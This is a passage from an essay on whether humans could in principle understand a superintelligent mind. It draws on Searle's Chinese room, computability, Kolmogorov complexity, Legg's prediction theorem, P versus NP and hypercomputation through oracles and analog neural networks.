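It is also not entirely clear whose understanding Deutsch's claim concerns. Fourmilab lists scientific instruments, computers and perhaps our own "intellectually transcendent" descendants as possible aids to explanation. In *David Deutsch’s worldview*, Gervet describes how Deutsch reasons further that if people can explain anything, they can also build anything that the laws of nature allow. Presumably that would include a mind more capable than ours. But if we built such a mind and it explained something that we could not follow, we would have created an understanding that we did not share.

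### Following the rules without understanding them

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment about a person in exactly the clerk's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it and the debate that followed. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in strings of characters. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes other strings out. He does not know that the strings coming in are questions and those going out are sensible answers. The people outside think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker, but Searle still does not understand a word of Chinese.

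Searle concluded that no computer could understand language merely by running a program. Philosophers still dispute this, but the argument about superintelligence doesn't depend on whether he was right about computers. A single case of a person carrying out the steps of some piece of thinking without understanding it is enough to cast doubt on the argument. Turing had already described such a case. He wrote a chess program for a person to carry out by hand, and the person did not need to know how to play chess, or even that the symbols stood for chess moves.

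The most common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block responded that his head would then contain two minds, one of which understood Chinese. Cole also pointed out that the answers to questions in Chinese such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" would not be Searle's.

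These replies may successfully defend the idea that a computer could understand Chinese. They do not show that the clerk understands, because everyone who gives them concedes that Searle himself does not understand Chinese. By the same reasoning, a person who worked through a superintelligence's program on paper would produce a very slow copy of it. The copy might understand everything that the original does, even if the person understood none of it.

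Adding more people would not help. In a story that Anatoly Mickevich published in 1961, 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium and spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they had translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

A defender of the argument can say that the clerk could study the rule book as well as obey it. The clerk could look for recurring groups of rules and name them, or change one rule and see how the answers change. Programmers do much the same when they turn machine code back into a readable programming language. Searle could also do better if he saw pictures along with the characters, since he might notice that one string always appeared with a picture of a hamburger. Several philosophers similarly suggested that a computer with a robot body could connect its symbols to the world as a child does.

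This is the most promising defence, but it changes the argument, because the person would now understand the superintelligence by investigating its program, not simply by being able to run it. The theory of computation guarantees that the person can generate as much evidence about the program as they like, but not that they will find a pattern in it that makes sense to them.

### Finite brains with fixed wiring

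Critics of Egan's view often object in online debates that brains are not universal machines. They point out that a brain's memory is limited and that nobody can wipe a brain and load a new program into it.

The point about memory is correct for an unaided brain. Suppose a device with ten internal states and no paper has to check whether a row of 1s is followed by an equal number of 0s. The row might contain one to eleven 1s, but the device has only ten states, so at least two of the eleven possible rows must leave it in the same state. It will then treat those two rows alike, and for some number of 0s it will get one of them wrong. If the device can write on paper, it can check rows of any length by crossing off one 1 and one 0 at a time until it runs out of either.

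So the claim of universality applies only to a mind that uses external aids such as paper. Paper is limited, but so is the memory of every real computer, including any that a superintelligence might run on. The difference in memory could be enormous, but it would be a difference of amount.

The objection about reprogramming is weaker, because a universal machine's own rule table is fixed too. Similarly, a clerk needs only the fixed skill of looking up and applying rules, and everything else can go in the rule book. If people are born with structures that shape their thinking, as Chomsky believes, they can evidently still follow written rules. But those structures might prevent them from making sense of what the rules do.

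### Where universality begins

Another reader of Egan's interview objected that earthworms also have neurons and senses, so the same reasoning would imply that they could understand us. The usual answer is that people invented the idea of following a rule book and can learn to do it, but nobody can teach an earthworm to. An animal's neurons might form a universal computer if someone rewired them, but that does not mean the animal can act as one.

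Critics also ask at what level of human ability universality is supposed to begin. Some people with severe intellectual disabilities cannot reliably follow written instructions, so any sharp threshold must lie within the human range, and the critics want to know what changes there.

A defender can answer that a person crosses the threshold once they can reliably get from one line of a calculation to the next. If they can also write down the results, they can work through a calculation of any length. This answer is clear, but it sets the threshold very low. A young child could learn to combine the words "true" and "false" by rule without knowing what the exercise was for. In principle that child could carry out the same computations as Einstein, so we can infer almost nothing about what someone understands from the fact that they are universal in this sense.

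If universality means being able to understand anything that can be explained, the threshold is far higher, and it is unclear whether anyone has reached it. Many people never manage to learn linear algebra, let alone quantum field theory. Deutsch's followers attribute this to differences in speed, knowledge and interest. They may be right, since people who give up on a subject usually have other demands on their time. But nobody has had a thousand years and unlimited tuition, so the differences between people can't settle whether everyone could eventually learn these subjects.

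### Thoughts that we could not notice

Supporters of universality sometimes argue that nobody has ever found an idea that humans cannot grasp, but opponents reply that we could not have noticed one.

The opponents are right that we could not produce an example by introspection, but we might detect one from outside. Suppose two kinds of card look identical to a colour-blind woman, and her friend says they are different colours. She can shuffle the cards, show them to him one at a time and ask which kind each one is. If he were guessing, he would get 20 in a row right about once in a million attempts, so she can establish that he is responding to a real difference that she cannot see. We could test a superintelligence's claim to have a concept we lack in much the same way. If it kept passing such tests, and a long and patient effort to teach us the concept kept failing, that would be some evidence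 of a limit on what we can understand, though we might still succeed with a better teacher.

Human history could not have provided much evidence of this kind. Until recently every teacher was human, so none could have taught a concept beyond the reach of all humans.

One reader of Egan's interview mentioned the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued against the idea that two minds could have conceptual schemes too different to translate into each other. On this reading, if aliens are thinking at all, we can translate their thoughts, given enough time. Davidson's argument is most persuasive when we can't translate any of a supposed language, since we would then have little reason to call it a language. But a superintelligence would probably share many of our concepts and could talk to us well about most things, so a few untranslatable ideas would not make us doubt that it was thinking.

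### The kinds of understanding that the argument secures

The argument is strongest for prediction. A person who had a superintelligence's program, its starting state and a record of its inputs could in principle work out what it would do without understanding why. They would usually get the answer long after the superintelligence had acted, which makes the prediction useless to anyone who has to respond in time. Egan allowed for this by making an exception for events in real time.

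The argument guarantees only part of what a reader wants when following a particular result. A person could check every line of a proof by rote, however long it was, and might still be as lost as Alpöge was in Claude's share of the Riemann proof.

The argument leaves open whether a person could share a superintelligence's concepts. If the superintelligence used some concept to sort things into two groups, a person could run the relevant part of its program and sort them in the same way. The person would then have a kind of representational access, because they would have an exact procedure for telling when the concept applied. But they could follow that procedure for years, as Searle imagined himself following a rule book, without being able to think with the concept.

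A working model of the whole mind would have to predict what the mind would do and explain why. Running the mind's program would supply predictions but not explanations, and it could not supply every prediction. Suppose someone wanted to know whether a superintelligence whose memory could keep growing would ever give up a certain belief. The simulation would eventually show the change if it were going to happen, but otherwise the person might go on simulating forever without finding out, because the question is a version of the halting problem.

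## What limited time, memory and description length put out of reach

Even a simulation that is certain to finish may take far too long to be of use to anyone. Suppose that a mind takes 10¹⁸ elementary steps in one second, and that a person who has its program takes one step a second without ever resting. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so to work through one second of the mind's thinking the person would need

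10¹⁸ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁰ years,

or about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. If the person had to keep one symbol from every step and fitted 3,000 on a sheet, the paper would form a pile some 33 million kilometres high, over 80 times the distance to the moon.

Other people could share the work if the mind did many steps at once. If it did a billion steps at a time, a billion people could each do one. But they would still have to go through a billion rounds in order, which would take about 32 years at one second per round.

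A computer as fast as the mind could run the same program in one second. It would take the same steps as the person, so we would see what the mind had done but not why. Faster computers can therefore match the mind's speed without improving our understanding of it.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects to the idea that humans could think anything an AI could because both are universal machines. Gwern grants that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years could perhaps understand human civilisation, but replies that no such ant will ever exist, and that the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant. The first point is a fair objection to arguments that assume people have unlimited time, although people, unlike the ant, have computers. The second raises the same problem as Searle's Chinese room. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should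 Care About Computational Complexity*, argues more generally that philosophers are wrong to treat efficiency as a mere practical detail once they know that something is computable.

### More time solves more problems

Complexity theory studies how much time, memory and other resources a problem requires. One of its basic results is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. Let *f*(*n*) and *g*(*n*) be two limits on the number of steps a machine may take on an input of length *n*. If *g* grows faster than *f* × log *f*, then

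some problem is solvable within *g*(*n*) steps but not within *f*(*n*) steps.

For example, there are yes-or-no problems that some machine can solve in about *n*³ steps and no machine can solve in *n*². (The limits must be ones that a machine can calculate quickly enough to use as a timer. For some artificial limits that break this rule, even vastly more time adds nothing.)

The proof adapts the program that did the opposite of H's answer about it. A machine takes the text of a program *p*, runs *p* on that text for at most *g*(*n*) steps, and gives the opposite answer if *p* answers in time. Any program that always finished within *f*(*n*) steps would give a different answer from this machine on its own text, or on a longer version padded with comments. So no such program can solve the problem the machine solves. The factor of log *f* allows for the extra steps needed to run another machine's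 program.

The theorem shows that some problems cannot be solved in too little time by any method, however clever. A similar theorem holds for memory. Together with later work, the time theorem shows that any method for finding perfect moves in chess on larger and larger boards needs a number of steps that grows exponentially.

The theorem compares how fast running times grow as inputs get longer, so it has less bearing on people and superintelligences than it seems to. Using a machine that is a billion times faster doesn't change that rate of growth, so the mind in the example above does not belong to a higher class than the person with the pencil. But the theorem does rule out one way of catching up, which is a single method that could work out what any program would answer after *t* steps and always do so in far fewer than *t* steps. Someone may still find a quick way to predict a particular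 mind.

### Descriptions that cannot be shortened

A theory of a mind also has to be short enough for someone to learn. The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If U is a universal machine and |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits, then

K(*x*) = the smallest |*p*| such that U(*p*) = *x*.

Choosing a different universal machine changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program of fixed length can make one such machine imitate the other.

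The string 010101…, continued for a million digits, has a very short description, "write 01 half a million times". The first million binary digits of π look patternless, but a short program can calculate them too. A record of a million tosses of a fair coin, however, almost certainly can't be produced by any program much shorter than the record itself.

For any length *n*, at least one string of *n* bits has no description shorter than itself. There are 2ⁿ such strings, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than *n* bits, and each program produces at most one string. By the same reasoning, fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string.

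If a mind's program were a terabyte long and incompressible, no complete theory of it could be shorter. At ten bits a second, the rough human rate given earlier, a person would need about 2,800 careers of full-time reading to learn it. A partial theory might still be short, just as someone can know that a coin is fair without knowing the result of every toss.

There is no general method for finding an object's description length. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that, for most objects that are complex, we cannot even prove that they are. Suppose a theory proves no falsehoods, and a program of 10,000 bits can list all its proofs one by one. We could change the program so that it stops at the first proof that some particular string has a description length above 20,000 bits, and prints that string. Writing the number 20,000 into the program takes only about 15 bits. If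 the new program ever stopped, its roughly 10,015 bits would have produced a string that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can produce. This is impossible, so the theory contains no such proof, even though almost every string of 30,000 bits has a description length above 20,000 bits.

Chaitin's result limits a theory's ability to prove that particular objects have no short description. People sometimes take it to mean that a theory cannot prove anything more complicated than itself, but the short rules of arithmetic prove infinitely many theorems, some of them very long.

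It also counts against confident claims that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible. The usual axioms of mathematics fit on a page or two. Someone relying on them could never prove that a superintelligence's program can't be described in, say, a hundred pages. They might still have good evidence that it can't, such as the failure of every attempt to find such a description.

### Predictors that must be complex

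A short theory of everything a mind might do would make that mind much easier to predict. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) examines how much a short theory could predict in general. A predictor sees the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s that some program generates, and guesses the next digit. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. It has no limits on time, memory or data.

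Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of description length up to *n* must itself have a description length of at least about *n*:

K(predictor) ≥ *n* − *c*, for some fixed number *c*.

The proof starts from the fact that every predictor fails on the sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guessed. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The opposing sequence begins with 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next, but the next digit is 0, and so on. The predictor is wrong about every digit of 101010…, a sequence that a child could continue. The program that generates the opposing sequence consists of the predictor and an instruction to reverse each guess, so it is barely longer than the predictor. A simple predictor therefore always fails on some simple sequence.

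Two of Legg's other results suggest that people with short theories may still be able to keep up with a complex world. First, a simple predictor can learn some arbitrarily complex sequences. If a billion random digits precede an endless row of 0s, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about every digit after the first billion. Second, and more importantly, one short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate for all large enough *n*. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore so slow to compute that no physical mind could produce much of one.

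So Legg's theorem does not show that the behaviour of a real superintelligence would require a complex theory. But the short predictor is far too slow to use. To guess the digit after the first 100, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or roughly 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. The obstacle here is time, and a longer theory with more of the answers built in might be fast enough.

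Legg also uses an argument like Chaitin's to show that for any given set of axioms, there is some complexity beyond which nobody can prove how powerful a predictor is. He estimates this limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and machine. He concludes that people will have to develop very general prediction methods mainly by experiment. A superintelligence working from a fixed set of axioms would have the same difficulty with its own successors.

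### Short programs without short cuts

A short description is not always a useful one. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as, roughly, the time needed to produce it from its shortest description. To stop a trivially longer program from changing the result, he allowed descriptions a few bits longer than the shortest:

depth(*x*) = the fewest steps in which any program of at most K(*x*) + *s* bits produces *x*,

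where *s* is a small number of bits. A million 0s are shallow, because a short program prints them at once. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because their shortest program simply contains them and copies them out. A deep object has a short program that takes a long time to run.

Bennett's example was a table of the positions of the moon and planets. It contains little more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves the reader from having to solve the equations. A superintelligence might offer us similar conclusions, which could follow from axioms we already accept and fit on a single page, yet take more steps to reach than all of humanity could carry out. We could learn such a conclusion in a minute, but we might learn little from the page about why it was true.

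Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by going through its steps. Adding up the numbers from 1 to a million is reducible. It looks as if it takes a million additions, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer almost immediately. Wolfram's favourite candidate for irreducibility is a rule for colouring a row of cells black or white, known as rule 30. A cell in the next row is black if exactly one of these statements is true of the current row:

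- The cell to its left is black.
- The cell itself or the cell to its right is black.

Writing 1 for black and starting from a single black cell, the first four rows are

1
111
11001
1101111

with each row centred under the one above. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1 and continues without any obvious pattern. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for settling questions about this column, including whether there is a short cut to its *n*th entry.

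Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, connect irreducibility with a theorem by the computer scientist Manuel Blum about the limits on speeding up computations. They suggest that the fastest way to predict some physical processes may always be to let them run, so no finite intelligence could have predictive insight into every possible system. They present this as an intuition. Proving that a particular process is irreducible is usually very hard.

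If a superintelligence's thinking were irreducible, neither we nor it could know its decisions much before it made them. That would limit prediction, but not every kind of understanding. A person can learn rule 30 in a minute and prove that the outermost cells of the pattern are always black, because the rule makes a cell black when, of the three cells above it, only the left or only the right is black. They can know this about the trillionth row without calculating that row.

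### Minds with more states than ours

In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) argues that humans could never fully understand minds with far more possible states than their own. He treats every mind as a program with finitely many possible states. Since there are infinitely many possible minds, some have far more states than a human mind. His argument relies on the pigeonhole principle, which is also why the ten-state device described earlier had to treat two of eleven rows alike.

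The principle would apply if understanding a mind required a separate mental state for each of its states. But people understand many things without representing every state separately. An odometer with enough wheels would have more possible readings than a brain has states, yet a child could understand it completely. The last wheel moves forward by one each mile, and any wheel that passes 9 moves the wheel to its left forward by one. Given paper and the current reading, the child can work out the next one. Yampolskiy says that a mind can understand another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy, and the child meets that test for the odometer.

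So whether we can understand something depends on whether a short rule governs its states, not only on how many states it has. Yampolskiy himself distinguishes minds with short descriptions from minds that resemble thousands of random digits. An unaided brain could not remember the odometer's reading, but a person could write it down on paper.

Would a superintelligence be more like the odometer or the random digits? Salamon and colleagues consider a similar question, whether efficient general intelligence follows from a few simple principles or is a collection of special tricks. They note that, given infinite computing power, a learning program that fits easily in 100 lines of Python code would eventually predict any source of data at least as well as any other program. That does not show that a mind running on a real computer could be so simple. They also note that complex learning evolved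 separately in primates, crows, parrots, elephants, and octopuses and their relatives, which would be surprising if it depended on an unlikely collection of tricks. They think the evidence weakly favours simple principles.

Even a mind built on simple principles would presumably know a vast number of particular facts. Salamon and colleagues compare a collection of special tricks to the Manhattan phone book, whose second half can't be produced by a simple edit of the first. But a person can understand how a phone book works, and look up any number in it, without knowing all the numbers. Whether that counts as "fully" understanding the phone book depends on what "fully" means.

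In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) wants explanations of a decision to be completely accurate and simpler than a copy of the system that made it. His example is a program that considers 100 facts about a loan applicant. A list of all 100 facts and the network's weights would be useless to most people, while an explanation that mentioned only the two most important facts could give the wrong result. He compares explaining to compressing a file without losing any information, and observes that some files cannot be compressed.

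The counting argument shows that incompressible decisions are possible, but not that a superintelligence would make them, because most of the strings it counts are noise. The demand for complete accuracy is also stricter than necessary. If two facts reproduced the program's decisions for 95 of every 100 applicants, that short explanation would be informative, and its failure rate would be known. Scientists routinely use such approximate explanations. They are less satisfactory for the other five applicants, or where a single unexpected decision could be disastrous.

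Yampolskiy goes on to say that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable, but one of his own examples suggests that only some accurate explanations are too long for people to understand. A chess program explains why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has only one legal reply each time, a novice can follow the complete explanation. If the opponent has three replies at each of 11 turns, a complete explanation covers 3¹¹ = 177,147 lines of play, and hardly anyone would read it.

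He also predicts a barrier at concepts that would require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ ranks people against one another. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 10²³ would score 250 or higher, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. A score of 250 doesn't correspond to any particular degree of difficulty, so we can't use it to identify which concepts are out of reach.

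His comparison with simpler kinds of machine is better. A device with a fixed memory cannot recognise some patterns that a device with more memory can, and he expects people will likewise fail to follow some of a superintelligence's explanations in practice. But he concedes that with infinite time people would belong to the same class of machine as the superintelligence, which makes the gap he describes a practical one.

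### Knowing everything about a program

In *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Arthur Charlesworth describes a limit that more time would not remove. His theorem, first published in 2006, concerns an agent A, such as a person, and a program S that tries to settle halting problems. S may give wrong answers or none. The theorem states that if A can correctly deduce certain facts about when S is right and wrong, A can also deduce that S lacks some of A's ability to settle halting problems.

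To see why, we can use S to build another program, S′, which works like D in the halting problem proof. S′ runs S to find out whether S′ will halt, then does the opposite of what S answers. If S never answers, S′ runs forever. Any answer S gives about S′ is therefore wrong. By assumption, A can prove whether S makes a mistake about S′, and which answer it gives. If S makes a mistake, A can conclude that the opposite answer is right. If S makes no mistake, it cannot have answered, so A can conclude that S′ runs forever. In both cases, A settles a question that S does not.

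Suppose that a superintelligence can settle every halting problem that a certain person can. By the theorem, the person cannot deduce all those facts about it, however long they live. This rules out only a very demanding kind of understanding. The person would have to be able to determine whether the superintelligence makes a mistake about each of infinitely many programs, and to back every verdict with a formal proof that a computer could check line by line. Programmers understand plenty of software without being able to do anything like this.

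In 2006 Charlesworth stated the theorem using the word "understand", but in the later article he refers only to what an agent can deduce. To derive a limit on understanding, he needs what he calls Knuth's Thesis, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. It holds that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires, among other things, the ability to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Charlesworth takes no position on whether the thesis is true. If it is, no agent can fully understand itself, because a program that accurately simulated the agent would have all the agent's abilities. He says the theorem appears to restrict only this deductive kind of self-understanding.

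A superintelligence would therefore have the same limit in reasoning about itself. Yampolskiy infers that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself. But a system that cannot prove infinitely many facts about its own answers may still be able to explain one of those answers, as people often explain how they did a sum.

### Problems that are hard for every mind

A superintelligence would also find many problems hard. A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if someone who is given a solution can confirm it that quickly. *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle. Putting it together may take a very long search, but anyone can see whether a finished puzzle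 is correct.

Every problem in P is also in NP, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, whether every problem in NP is also in P is an open question. The entry says the conjecture that P and NP differ is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. If the conjecture is true, no method solves every problem in NP quickly, whoever uses it.

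One such problem is to find a set of answers to *n* yes-or-no questions that satisfies a list of conditions. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers. A person who tested one set a second could try them all within a year for up to 24 questions. A mind that tested 10¹⁸ a second, a quintillion times faster, could handle only 60 more questions, or 84, because each extra question doubles the work. Some methods are faster than exhaustive search, but if P differs from NP, none of them is fast in every case.

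Gwern warns against concluding from hardness results that AI systems cannot be much better than people. These results usually concern exact answers to the worst cases. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is at least as hard as anything in NP. Yet people with computers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest. P ≠ NP would rule out a fast method for solving every NP problem, but AI systems could still have a large advantage over people without one. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots would need only better imperfect methods than ours to defeat humanity.

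A short description of a system might exist but be impossible to find, which could also weaken the reply that people understand large systems by compressing them. Modern encryption relies on something similar. A short program with a 256-bit key can generate billions of digits that look random. Without the key, the obvious way to find the pattern is to try all 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁷⁷ keys, which would take the fast mind more than 10⁵¹ years. Nobody has proved that there is no quicker way, and there would be one if P equalled NP. A superintelligence might use a pattern that is just as hard to discover, both for us and for a second superintelligence. But the first could easily teach it to either of us, since even a person could read the key in under a minute.

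In a 2008 article, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij used complexity theory to argue that human cognition must be tractable, meaning that minds can only perform computations that need a realistic amount of time and memory. If a psychological theory implies that people solve a problem that would take them billions of years, either the theory is wrong or people are solving an easier problem.

A problem that is hard in general can be tractable in the situations people face. Suppose a task takes 2ᵏ × *n* steps, where *n* is the number of items involved and *k* is the number that interact in complicated ways. With *n* = 1,000, the task takes about a million steps if *k* = 10, but more than 10³⁰³ if *k* = 1,000. Van Rooij therefore recommends that psychologists look for features of a task, like *k*, that are small in everyday life and explain how people cope.

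She and several colleagues later used complexity theory to argue that nobody will create AI with human-level cognition by machine learning. ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* reports that they imagined engineers with perfect data and the most efficient learning methods possible, and concluded that even these engineers would run out of natural resources long before they got close. Such a result depends on how general the learning problem is. If it covers every possible pattern of behaviour, it may not apply to the more regular behaviour of actual people, just as the travelling salesman problem is hard in general but people have solved it for 85,900 cities. AI systems have also produced the mathematical proofs described earlier, though those do not establish human-level ability at everything.

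The original thesis is easier to accept, and it should also apply to a superintelligence, whose thinking would have to be tractable for a machine of its speed and memory. If P differs from NP, it could not have a fast general method for solving problems in NP, so it would have to rely on rules of thumb, stored knowledge and special features of the problems it meets. It could teach people many of these one at a time, as a chess teacher does, though it might have far more than anyone could learn.

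## Whether infinite computation or infinite precision would make the gap absolute

The universality argument fails if a superintelligence could perform hypercomputation, which means computing something that no Turing machine can. It might do so by completing infinitely many steps or by working with quantities that have infinitely many digits. Nobody has built a machine capable of hypercomputation.

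### Oracles

In 1939, Turing described a more powerful machine, an ordinary Turing machine that can also consult an "oracle", which gives the right answer to certain questions in a single step. He did not explain how an oracle might work, and said only that it could not be a machine. An oracle for the halting problem would correctly answer whether any given program halts.

Such an oracle would settle many famous problems. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is the sum of 3 and 5. Someone could write a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If the oracle showed that this program never stops, the conjecture would be true.

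Other problems would remain. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and nobody knows whether there is a largest pair. For any number *x*, the oracle could determine whether there is a pair beyond *x*, because a program can search upwards from *x* and stop when it finds one. A person could ask about *x* = 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. If there is a largest pair, the oracle will eventually answer that a search never stops, but otherwise the person will keep asking forever without settling the question.

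Logicians classify such questions by how many times they alternate between "there is" and "for every". In the arithmetical hierarchy, where P stands for any property that a Turing machine can check, the first levels contain statements of these forms:

- Σ₁: there is an *x* such that P(*x*).
- Σ₂: there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, P(*x*, *y*).
- Σ₃: there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, there is a *z* such that P(*x*, *y*, *z*).

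"This program stops" belongs to Σ₁ because it means that there is a step at which the program has stopped. "There is a largest pair of twin primes" has the form of Σ₂ because it means that there is an *x* such that no *y* above *x* begins a pair.

A halting oracle decides every statement in Σ₁ but not every statement in Σ₂, because machines with the oracle have a halting problem of their own. They cannot solve it, again because a program like D does the opposite of whatever they predict about it. A stronger oracle could solve that problem, but machines that used it would have yet another halting problem, so the hierarchy has no top.

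### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

A machine could do the work of a halting oracle if it kept speeding up. Suppose that it takes half a second over its first step, a quarter of a second over its second, and half as long each time after that. Since

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

it completes infinitely many steps in one second. To find out whether a program stops, the machine simulates the program and switches on a lamp if it does. After one second, the lamp is on if the program stops and off if it runs forever.

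Physics appears to rule this machine out. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used quantum mechanics to calculate that a system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is a constant of nature. A computer that could use all the energy in one kilogram of matter would be limited to about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, which is too slow for the accelerating machine's 169th step. Each further step needs twice the energy of the one before, so even 10⁵³ kilograms, roughly the mass of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, would add only about 176 steps.

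Another proposal relies on time passing differently for the computer and its user, rather than on speeding up the computer. In 2002 Gábor Etesi and István Németi described a computer that runs forever outside a spinning black hole while its user falls in. According to general relativity, the computer's infinite future can fit into a finite stretch of the user's life. The computer sends a signal if its program stops, so if no signal has come by a certain moment, the user knows the program will never stop. But the computer would need unlimited memory and energy and would have to keep working forever. The user couldn't come back out to tell anyone the answer, and nobody knows whether the inside of a real black hole matches the equations.

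### One number that contains every answer

Infinite precision offers another route. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied networks with a fixed number of units, each of which holds a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each unit calculates

new *x*ᵢ = σ(Σ*a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ + Σ*b*ᵢⱼ*u*ⱼ + *c*ᵢ),

where the *x*ⱼ are the units' present values, the *u*ⱼ are inputs, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed weights. The function σ cuts off the result at both ends, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

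If all the weights are ratios of whole numbers, these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. According to Siegelmann (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, about 1,000 units are enough for a universal machine. If the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can compute more than Turing machines can, and one suitable weight is enough to give them this extra power.

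A simple case shows how. Put all programs in a numbered list, and let *r* be the decimal whose *n*th digit is 3 if program *n* stops and 1 if it runs forever. If programs 1 and 4 stop but 2 and 3 do not, *r* begins 0.3113. A network can read the digits by repeating two calculations:

answer = σ(10*r* − 2)

new *r* = 10*r* − 1 − (2 × answer)

At the start, 10*r* is 3.113…, so the answer is σ(1.113…) = 1, which means program 1 stops. The new *r* is 0.113…, the old one without its first digit. In the next round the answer is σ(−0.87…) = 0, so program 2 runs forever. After *n* rounds the network has the answer for program *n*, so it solves the halting problem with a little multiplication and subtraction.

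The digits 1 and 3 leave gaps between the possible values of *r*. Without gaps, two numbers such as 0.0999… and 0.1000… could be arbitrarily close and still begin with different digits, and the network could not reliably tell them apart. Siegelmann and Sontag use the same trick in their proof, where the number encodes a whole family of circuits in base 9 using only the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

Reading a table this way is slow, because there are 2ⁿ programs of *n* bits and the network may need about that many rounds to reach the right one. Siegelmann and Sontag prove that, for any yes-or-no problem, some network of this type can solve it in exponential time. In polynomial time, the networks can solve only the problems in a class called P/poly. These are the problems that a Turing machine could solve in polynomial time if it received a hint of limited size for each input length. P/poly still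 contains some undecidable problems, because the hints need not be computable.

The number *r* exists, since every program either stops or doesn't. Turing's theorem rules out a program that prints the digits of *r*, not *r* itself, so there is no contradiction.

### Where the digits would come from

The logician Martin Davis objected in 2004 that these networks only give back what somebody has put into them. If a network's weights are uncomputable, uncomputable answers are no surprise. In the simple case above, an engineer who wanted to set *r* correctly would already have to know which programs stop.

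Nature might supply an uncomputable number, but not necessarily one that encodes the halting table. Siegelmann and Sontag compare their real weights to physical constants such as the stiffness of a spring, which affect how a system behaves even though nobody can measure them exactly. A spring's exact stiffness might well be uncomputable, since there are far more real numbers than programs and almost all real numbers are therefore uncomputable. But if a number's digits were 1s and 3s chosen at random, the chance that the first hundred matched the halting table would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰.

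Testing also could not confirm that a machine held the right number. We could check its answer that a program stops by running the program and waiting, but we might wait forever if the answer was that the program never stops. However many correct answers the machine had given, an ordinary computer with a long enough table could have given the same ones.

### Noise and the limits of matter

Physical quantities also fluctuate. Each round of the simple example multiplies any error in *r* by ten, so an error of 10⁻²⁰ makes the answers unreliable from about the 20th onwards. Siegelmann and Sontag claim that their networks are somewhat robust, since small enough errors do not change the result. But the error their proof allows shrinks exponentially as the computation gets longer.

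Persistent random noise weakens such a network much more. Maass and Orponen prove in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that any reasonable kind of noise, however slight, reduces the network to the power of a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states and no paper to write on. This holds even if the weights are arbitrary real numbers, the network has unlimited time, and it only has to be right somewhat more often than chance. Roughly speaking, noise blurs together states that are very close, so only a finite number of differences can have a reliable effect.

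Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, limits a network still more. Maass and Sontag show that a network with this noise cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0. The noise occasionally produces a very large disturbance, so the network gradually loses its record of the first digit. If each step had a one-in-a-million chance of wiping the record, the chance that it survived ten million steps would be about 1 in 22,000.

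Noise removes the extra power that analog machines were supposed to get from infinitely many digits. But these theorems concern networks with a fixed number of noisy units. With paper or some other growing memory, and enough protection against errors, such a network could still do what a Turing machine does.

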